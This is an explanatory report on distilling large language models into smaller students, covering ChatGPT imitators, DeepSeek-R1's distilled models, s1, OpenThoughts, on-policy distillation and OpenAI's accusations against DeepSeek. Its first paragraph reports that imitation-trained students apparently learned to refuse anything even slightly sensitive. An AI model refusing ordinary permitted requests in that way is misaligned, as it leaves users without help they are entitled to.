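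Student models also learn easily to refuse harmful requests. In the Berkeley tests, they produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. Wang and colleagues found that a student can even become less toxic than ChatGPT. On a test that tries to provoke hateful text about various groups, plain LLaMA with 13 billion weights produced toxic text 82.6% of the time and ChatGPT 27.7%. After training on ShareGPT conversations, LLaMA did so only 2.5% of the time. They suspect that their students had learned to refuse anything even slightly sensitive, whereas OpenAI's models balanced caution with helpfulness.

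### Why the raters missed the difference

A rater can see at a glance whether an answer is well organised, but has to know the subject or look it up to notice that the answer gets REINFORCE wrong. The Berkeley crowd workers, who earned about $15 an hour, were not specialists, and Gudibande and colleagues think they often chose the answer that sounded more confident.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this more directly by instructing language models to write more or less assertively and having crowd workers mark the errors. The workers underestimated how often the answers contained factual errors and contradictions, and an answer's assertiveness distorted their judgement. A student model that copies ChatGPT's tone therefore makes its own mistakes harder to detect.

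Length has a similar effect. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), human and machine judges compared answers with deliberately introduced flaws. Both often favoured longer answers, with experts doing so least and GPT-4 most. In GPT-4's judgments, answers with several minor factual errors had an Elo rating of 1,206, while short, correct answers had 1,096. That gap means the flawed answer should win about 65% of the time. Replacing crowd workers with GPT-4, as LMSYS did, therefore does not remove the problem. In the Berkeley study, GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers did, but its ratings followed the same trends.

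Wang and colleagues compared students trained on different datasets and found a correlation of 0.96 between their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and the average number of unique tokens in their answers. They doubt that GPT-4 was only counting tokens, because the model performs well on other tasks. But students trained on ShareGPT's long replies had the highest win rates at every model size, even though they didn't lead on most benchmarks.

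The choice of prompts also helped the students. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding and non-English prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't assess them reliably. This was sensible, but ChatGPT was far ahead in coding. LMSYS pointed out that good chatbots could handle the instructions in the Alpaca comparison so well that humans had trouble telling them apart.

### Imitation did better in other tests

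Other researchers soon found that training on ChatGPT conversations could improve benchmark scores. Zheng and colleagues tested several student models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers scored out of 10 by GPT-4. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for comparison.

| Model | Imitation data (tokens) | MMLU | Gap closed | MT-Bench | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | none | 35.2 | – | 2.74 | – |
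| Alpaca, 7 billion | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 14% | 4.54 | 35% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 6% | 5.95 | 62% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 34% | 6.00 | 63% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | none | 47.0 | – | 2.61 | – |
| Vicuna, 13 billion, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 22% | 6.39 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0 | – | 7.94 | – |

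The two 7-billion-weight Vicunas support the Berkeley finding about style. The first learned from only 3,000 carefully chosen conversations but scored almost the same on MT-Bench as the second, which had 77 times as much data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality dataset can quickly teach a model the style that GPT-4 prefers.

The MMLU scores rose as the students got more data, which contradicts another Berkeley finding. Trained on all the conversations, the smaller Vicuna matched a plain LLaMA nearly twice its size. The Berkeley group had stopped at 150 million tokens, but the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a Vicuna trained on 184 million tokens had already reached 44.1. The two groups also selected their conversations differently, and neither study isolates the cause.

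How close Vicuna came to its teacher depended on the subject. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of several chatbots, the 13-billion-weight Vicuna won 47.5% of its matchups on humanities questions, while GPT-3.5 won 53.8% and LLaMA won 10.1%. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18.0%, GPT-3.5 won 63.8% and LLaMA won 7.5%. Vicuna had therefore closed about 86% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in humanities, but only about 19% in mathematics. Humanities questions often call for a readable overview, but good presentation can't replace the definite answer that a mathematics problem requires.

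Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture of gains and losses when they trained the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on a dozen datasets, one at a time. Training on ShareGPT conversations raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3, closing 27% of the gap to ChatGPT, and its GSM8K score from 14.5 to 27.0, closing 20%. But its score fell from 43.2 to 30.5 on a test in 11 languages, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. The researchers suspect that the model lost some of its earlier abilities because the training data contained so little text in languages other than English.

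Some of the improvement on MMLU may again come from learning how to answer. Wang and colleagues gave their models no example questions, while Zheng and colleagues gave five. Plain LLaMA scored 42.3 without examples and 47.0 with them, so part of the seven-point gain from imitation could come from learning what the examples would have shown.

Wang and colleagues see their results as a partial reply to the Berkeley study. They agree that the available datasets could not bring a student close to OpenAI's best models. But different datasets improved different skills, so they argue that imitation can improve a student significantly if the data covers enough skills and subjects.

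Their results also support the Berkeley advice to improve the base model. Meta trained the next version, LLaMA 2, on twice as much text. With 13 billion weights and no fine-tuning, it scored 52.0 on MMLU, more than the first LLaMA reached after fine-tuning on any of the dozen datasets. Larger base models gained less from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a mixture of human-written and OpenAI-generated examples raised the MMLU score by 13.3 points for the model with 7 billion weights and by half a point for the one with 65 billion.

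### Orca and the case for explanations

The Berkeley group had tested only simple ways of collecting a teacher's answers and acknowledged that better methods might exist. Microsoft's Orca (2023) proposed one, arguing that a student model learns more from explanations and far more varied prompts than from short answers.

A teacher that answers only "408" to 17 × 24 gives the student one product. Writing out that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408 shows the student a method it can apply to other numbers. Varied prompts also matter, because a student that has seen explanations only for multiplication has no example to follow when a user asks it to find the flaw in an argument.

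One of Wang and colleagues' datasets, which contained 100,000 examples in which humans had written out the steps to an answer, allows a rough check of the first idea. Training on it raised LLaMA's GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0 and closed 41% of the gap to ChatGPT, twice as much as the ShareGPT conversations did. Training on Alpaca's data instead lowered the score to 9.5. Length can't explain the difference, because the worked answers averaged 53 tokens, slightly fewer than Alpaca's.

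However, the student that learned from worked answers did not do well at everything. Its programming score fell from 28.6 to 23.7, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to text-davinci-003's only 6% of the time. These results fit Orca's emphasis on variety, but they are only indirect evidence for its approach, because humans had written the explanations. A language model's explanation may contain a false step that leads to a correct answer, and a student would copy the false step too.

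Orca's argument also does not establish how much explanations and more varied prompts each contribute, because a student that gets both together could have improved through either. A higher score does not show whether the student has acquired a new ability or has learned to write out steps that its base model could already perform.

Later work has narrowed two of the Berkeley claims: that broad imitation barely improves benchmark scores, and that more data does not help. Training on long reasoning traces would weaken both claims further. The finding that a strong base model is important has held up.

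## Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

The Berkeley models learned from at most 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text, much of it ordinary conversation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1. It trained them on nearly 30 times as much text, most of it long solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) discloses the teacher, the base models and the amount of training data, which makes this the best-documented test of imitation in language models. Whether R1 itself had learned from OpenAI's outputs is disputed, but that doesn't change what the six smaller models gained from R1.

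### The data and the students

DeepSeek built R1 mainly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software could check. It first tried this method alone on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its steps and went back when one failed.

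The students' training data was a by-product of the next stage of R1's training. An unfinished version of R1 answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers with readable traces, about 600,000 of them. Roughly 200,000 more examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and software engineering. DeepSeek took some of these from the training data of its ordinary chatbot, DeepSeek-V3. The full set contains 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The average example is about 80 times as long as a reply in Alpaca's data.

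DeepSeek fine-tuned six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on this set, going through it two or three times, and used no reinforcement learning on them. The table gives their scores in per cent, with sizes in billions of weights (B). MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For the majority vote, DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

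| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
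| Qwen student, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student outscored GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model without long reasoning traces, on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%), but it scored lower on GPQA (33.8% to 49.9%).

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same base

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B using reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts.

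DeepSeek doesn't give scores for Qwen2.5-32B before training. As a starting point, the table uses the nearest available figures, which are the scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba had already trained that version to follow instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
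| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after imitating R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Gap closed by reinforcement learning | 38% | 57% | 27% |
| Gap closed by imitation | 86% | 77% | 58% |

Imitation closed 86% of the gap between the starting model and R1 on AIME (45.9 of 53.1 points) and 58% on GPQA (13.1 of 22.5 points). Both shares are probably too low, because they use the instruction-trained version's scores as the starting point, and the raw base that DeepSeek used probably scored lower. But even if the raw base had only guessed on GPQA's four-option questions and scored 25%, imitation would have closed 80% of the gap there, still less than on AIME.

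Comparing the student with R1 is also slightly unfair, because an unfinished version of R1 generated the traces. That version scored 74.0% on AIME and 70.7% on GPQA. Measured against it, the student closed 97% of the gap on AIME and 60% on GPQA.

Imitation clearly beat reinforcement learning here, but DeepSeek reports only one reinforcement learning recipe on this base, and a better one might have closed more of the gap. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1, of which creating the training examples took only 5,000. A follower that obtains the examples avoids nearly all of that computation, but someone still has to train the teacher. DeepSeek concludes that imitation is economical, but that surpassing the best existing systems may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

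Imitation has another advantage for small models. In early experiments, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but repetitive. A small model that almost never solves a problem gets few rewards to learn from, whereas a model trained by imitation gets a complete solution for every training problem.

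### Why the student gained less in science

Mathematics made up 49% of the training examples and programming 26%, while only 1.3% were labelled as science and engineering.

The two tests also differ in how much they depend on knowing specific facts. A competition problem usually requires a modest number of theorems applied in a long, careful sequence, and hundreds of thousands of traces demonstrate how to do that. A chemistry question may depend on how one particular reagent behaves. If the base model doesn't know this, the training data may never mention it, as with the copies of ChatGPT, and the model can't work it out by checking its reasoning carefully.

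DeepSeek's development of R1 allows a rough test of these explanations. Before the last round of reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples. The resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME and 71.2% on GPQA, almost as high as the finished R1. The small amount of science in the data did not hold back a base with 671 billion weights, which suggests that its own base mainly held back the Qwen student.

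The number of weights may explain why this affected science more than mathematics. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so it does little more computation per token than the 32B student, but it has about 21 times as many weights to store facts in. This is an inference, since the two base models also differ in design and training text.

### What smaller students lose

The 1.5B student scores 10 points lower than the 32B student on MATH-500, but 44 points lower on AIME. Small errors could produce this pattern if they add up over longer solutions. Suppose a larger model gets each step right 99% of the time and a smaller one 96%. They would solve a four-step problem 96% and 85% of the time, and a 30-step problem 74% and 29% of the time. I chose these numbers to resemble the scores, and real models can sometimes correct their mistakes.

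The majority-vote results support this explanation. On AIME, the 7B student succeeds on 55.5% of single attempts, compared with 72.6% for the 32B student. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raises both scores to 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 problems. The smaller student can find the right answer to about as many problems, but less reliably. Voting doesn't close the gap for the 1.5B student, which reaches only 52.7%.

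Facts are harder to recover by repeated attempts, and GPQA scores fall steadily as the models get smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse than larger ones on tasks that require a lot of recall. It suggests that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad range of abilities.

The students differ in their starting models as well as in size. The two smallest started from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B students started from general ones. The smallest students would probably have done worse on AIME if they had started from general models too.

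### Had the base models already seen the problems?

A student's score could also be high because its base model had been trained on test problems from the web. DeepSeek filtered its own data by removing texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that paraphrased problems could have passed this filter. It also took the mathematics problems for fine-tuning only from competitions held before 2023.

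These precautions don't cover the students' base models, which Alibaba and Meta had trained. The MATH problems had been public since 2021, and the 2024 AIME took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Measuring the share of the gap closed removes part of the problem, because any answer the base model could already reproduce counts towards its starting score. But fine-tuning might help a model use a solution it had only partly memorized.

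Problems written after the student was finished provide a better check. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested the 7B student on two competitions from February 2025. It scored 38.0% on AIME 2025 and 25.0% on HMMT, a harder contest. In the same evaluation, it scored 51.3% on AIME 2024. Its AIME score therefore fell 13 points between the two years, while R1's fell only about five, from 79.8% to 75%, according to DeepSeek's figures.

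An older Qwen mathematics model of the same size, which DeepSeek tested on both exams, provides a rough baseline. It scored 7.9% on the 2024 exam and 4.6% on the 2025 exam. By this measure, the student closed 60% of the gap to R1 on the 2024 problems and 47% on the 2025 problems, so most of the improvement remained on problems it can't have seen. Contamination may explain some of the difference. The 2025 problems may also have been harder, which would hurt a weaker model more, or the difference may partly be chance, because each exam has only 30 problems.

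The base models may also have picked up reasoning habits from other models' traces on the web. To address this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The training raised its score to 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, so a base model can learn to reason without having read such traces. DeepSeek did not report results for training this model on R1's outputs, so it's unclear how much the web traces helped the newer base models.

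### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Training can raise a score in two ways. The model may learn to solve problems that its base never could, or it may only solve more reliably what the base could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

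pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve 99.4% of the problems on average, and the trained model only 50%.

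Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

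The 7B model trained on R1's reasoning, by contrast, still outperformed its base model when both were given many attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a teacher, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes its existing ones more likely.

The comparison was uneven, though. The main reinforcement learning models in mathematics practised on two standard sets of problems and were told only whether each answer was right. The student received 800,000 examples from a teacher with nearly 100 times as many weights. It may have improved more because it was given more information.

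*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates the effects of reasoning from those of knowledge. It compares the base model and DeepSeek's student model with another student trained on a teacher's answers, but only to questions the base could already answer correctly in some attempts. The paper concludes that imitation widens a model's abilities when it brings new knowledge, but not when it brings only new reasoning patterns. If this is right, the 800,000 examples contained more facts and techniques than their small share of science suggests.

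Yue's conclusion that reinforcement learning does not extend what a model can solve is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reviews the debate and reports that some later studies did find such gains when the training was longer and more carefully controlled. AlphaGo Zero improved from random play, which also suggests that reinforcement learning does not inherently limit a system to its starting abilities.

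A developer can use both distillation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning on its students to others, and two teams applied it to the 7B student, producing AceReason and Skywork-OR1. In tests by Guha and colleagues, these models scored 50.7% and 47.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for the original student.

### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

A student model may need far fewer examples than DeepSeek used. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours.

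Their model, s1, also uses a trick called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software can suppress the marker that ends the trace and add the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. The software can also cut off a trace that gets too long. The table compares s1 with other students of the same size, using scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected.

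| Student, 32B | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
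| DeepSeek's student | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Without budget forcing, s1 gained 23 points on AIME, about half as much as DeepSeek's student gained from 800 times as many examples. s1's teacher, Gemini, scored 60.0%, so s1 closed 70% of the gap between its starting model and Gemini, or 90% with budget forcing. These percentages are imprecise because the test had only 30 problems. The starting model solved eight, s1 solved 15, and Gemini solved 18. Budget forcing raised s1's total by two.

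Nearly half of the 1,000 examples ended in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem, and the student improved despite the wrong answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the base model. On this view, the examples mainly taught the model to use long traces, much as Alpaca's data taught LLaMA to answer questions.

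Picking the examples at random, only by length or only for variety lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Guojun Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that the apparent benefit of longer reasoning under budget forcing came largely from cutting traces short, which lowers the score at short lengths. Models such as R1, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason for longer, reach higher peak scores.

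The success with 1,000 examples also depends on a capable base model. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. Guha and colleagues list a 7B model trained on the same set that scored only 14.3%. Small models seem to need many more examples, presumably because they start with less of the skill.

### OpenThoughts and the choice of teacher

In the OpenThoughts project, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which data makes the best small reasoning model. Each experiment changed one part of the training recipe. They normally trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples so that they could compare the results directly.

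Guha and colleagues' most surprising finding was that student models learned more from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, even though QwQ-32B scored lower on the tests. They used QwQ-32B to write the 1.2 million examples in their final dataset.

A weaker model might teach better because a stronger one may skip steps that a small student can't fill in. Another possible reason is that QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student, so its traces may have been closer to text that the student would write itself. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

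A better teacher can still help. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that s1's creators later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, and they recommend the resulting model over the original. But benchmark scores alone are a poor guide to choosing a teacher. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert writes that leading open projects have struggled to get good results with the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. A follower that loses access to the leader's model may therefore lose less than the difference in scores suggests.

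Other results from OpenThoughts contradict common practice. Filtering out wrong answers brought no significant gain, although DeepSeek had kept only correct ones. One or two excellent sources of questions worked better than a mixture of eight or 16. Collecting several answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset by a factor of 16 or more, and the larger dataset improved the student significantly. This doesn't fit well with s1, where 59,000 examples were hardly better than 1,000. OpenThoughts' smaller student probably explains some of the disagreement.

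The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for R1's 7B student. It scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, a lead of 15 points. Its lead on GPQA was larger, at 53.7% to 33.2%, so better data can improve science scores even in a small model. The teacher can't account for the entire lead, because OpenThinker3-7B also had 50% more examples and a general base model instead of one specialised in mathematics.

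GPQA scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. DeepSeek reported 49.1% for the same 7B student that scored 33.2% here. That 16-point difference is larger than the 32B student's gain on GPQA, so the 58% share calculated earlier is less certain than the 86% on AIME.

### Grading the student's own attempts

The students described so far all learned from finished solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes its own solution and the teacher grades every token. This method applies the idea behind DAgger to language models.

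For each token, the training compares two probabilities, the one the student gave it and the one the teacher gives it after the same preceding text. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) sets out a common version, in which the reward for token yᵢ is

rᵢ = log P_teacher(yᵢ) − log P_student(yᵢ)

Suppose the student writes that 17 × 4 is 58. It gave "58" a probability of 50%, while the teacher gave it 0.5%. The reward is log 0.01, or about −4.6, so training makes that token much less likely. If both models gave the preceding tokens the same probabilities, the reward for each of those tokens is zero.

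On average, maximising this reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text that the student writes. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses a fuller version, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each point. For the language model *Motif 3* (2026), the developers could have made this full comparison but used only the teacher's probability for the token the student had written. They trained seven specialist models and used each to grade the student in its own field, without checking whether the final answers were correct.

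Alibaba's Qwen team found that on-policy distillation gained about 15 times as many points per GPU-hour on AIME 2024 as reinforcement learning did, a result Thinking Machines cited in 2025.

DeepSeek's students did not learn this way, although R1's public weights would let anyone use it as a grader. One practical obstacle is that models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so their token probabilities can't be compared directly. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) mentions methods for dealing with this, and notes that on-policy distillation can improve some skills much more than others.

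The student must also be reasonably good already. If every attempt goes wrong in the first few lines, most of the text the teacher grades does not lead to a solution. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on finished solutions first, as Motif 3's developers did, and then have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

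## OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek openly described how its six small models learned from R1, but the source of R1's own abilities is disputed. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, American companies and officials suggested that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. They have since made similar claims about later DeepSeek models.

### The statements of January 2025

In OpenAI's first public statement, a spokesperson said that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distil the leading American models, but did not name DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of doing this, and DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI was looking into. OpenAI and Microsoft also began investigating whether DeepSeek had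 obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report a year later in The Straits Times, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details of that evidence.

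FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says that OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 had been partly trained on ChatGPT. OpenAI's statement to the press was more cautious. The bans show that OpenAI suspected some of its users, but not what those users did with the text they collected.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

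Engadget mentions reports that DeepSeek's chatbot cited OpenAI's policies in its answers, and some users had seen DeepSeek-V3 introduce itself as ChatGPT. Its use of the name doesn't prove OpenAI's accusations, because a model can pick up the name without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI.

By 2024, the web contained a huge number of ChatGPT's answers, many in articles and forum posts that named the chatbot. If most of the AI assistants in a base model's training text are called ChatGPT, "ChatGPT" is a likely continuation when a user asks an assistant its name. The developer could also have used a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, like the one used to train Vicuna.

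Suppose 90% of models deliberately trained on ChatGPT's outputs sometimes claim to be ChatGPT, and 60% of models trained only on ordinary web text do so too. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model was deliberately copied should raise that estimate to only 60% after seeing it make this claim. These percentages are invented, but the claim is weak evidence of deliberate copying whenever it is also common among models that didn't copy deliberately.

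The absence of such slips would also prove little, since a developer can delete every mention of OpenAI from the copied text. A shared error that is specific to one teacher model and rare on the web would be better evidence, as would records linking particular requests to a training set.

### What OpenAI's terms forbid

OpenAI's customers may use what its models write for most purposes, but not to develop models that compete with OpenAI's own. Training a general chatbot on ChatGPT's answers would break this rule, but a shop could use ChatGPT's labels to train a program that sorts customer emails, because that program wouldn't compete with OpenAI. Engadget describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on customers training their own models on the outputs, and adds that business customers may distil OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own platform.

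Distillation is not illegal in itself, but according to Toner, the distillation that American companies have reported is a breach of contract. She adds that trade secret law might apply if distillation let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

A contract also binds only those who agree to it. If DeepSeek's staff opened accounts and used the answers to train R1, they broke the terms. But if DeepSeek collected ChatGPT's answers from public websites, it may never have accepted any terms covering them, even though the effect on the model could be similar.

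Engadget also found OpenAI's complaint hypocritical, because authors and other creators have accused OpenAI of training on their work without consent. These accusations may affect how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, but they do not change what its terms prohibit.

### DeepSeek's reply in *Nature*

DeepSeek's fullest answer came in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added details, including the kinds of data it had used.

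In its exchange with the reviewers, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The longer version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, states that DeepSeek trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. DeepSeek conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

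DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out the use of answers from other companies' models or outside help with ordinary conversation. It also doesn't cover the models DeepSeek released after the original R1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other groups' replications showed that its method probably worked without them.

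### What copying could have added to R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives scores for each stage of R1's development, from which readers can work out where another company's outputs could have helped. The table shows two tests of reasoning (AIME and GPQA) and two of how well a model follows instructions and answers users' requests (IF-Eval and Arena-Hard).

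| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | base model, then reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | base model, then a few thousand example traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | base model, then about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
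| R1 | Dev3, then more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best defence because DeepSeek trained it from the base model without example solutions. Software checked its final answers in mathematics against the correct ones and ran its code against test cases. A format reward, weighted equally with correctness, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places. R1-Zero still scored within two points of the finished R1 on AIME, and higher than R1 on GPQA.

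Another company's answers can't replace the attempts in this kind of training, because the model has to make them itself. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. If solution i earned the reward rᵢ, the training used the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation)

and made solutions with positive scores more likely. Suppose two of the 16 are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct solution scores about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

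This makes the base model's starting ability very important. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning. A model that solves a given problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. AI-written solutions on the web could therefore have helped R1-Zero by making its base model better at mathematics.

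Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much text from OpenAI's models helped, since that would require training a second V3-Base without it. The older Qwen2-Math-7B learned to reason without training on traces from OpenAI's reasoning models, but its training data may have included many ordinary ChatGPT answers.

The few thousand example traces used to train Dev1 are a more obvious place to look for copying. They raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, so a small set of good traces can make a large difference. According to DeepSeek, these traces came from R1-Zero and were then rewritten by people and language models to be easier to read. Traces secretly obtained from another company's model could have had the same effect, but R1-Zero had already scored almost 19 points higher than Dev1 without training on any example traces.

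Outside models could more easily have helped with R1's ordinary conversation than with its reasoning. About 200,000 of the 800,000 examples used to train Dev3 were for tasks other than reasoning, and their answers could have come from any good chatbot. To train the part of its system that rewards helpful answers, DeepSeek had its own DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. An outside model could have done this judging instead, and a stronger one from OpenAI might have done it better.

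Rewards of this kind were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Over the whole round, R1's Arena-Hard score rose by 17 points and its AIME score by less than two. If DeepSeek did secretly use OpenAI's models in these stages, doing so would have made R1 a more pleasant assistant but barely improved its mathematics.

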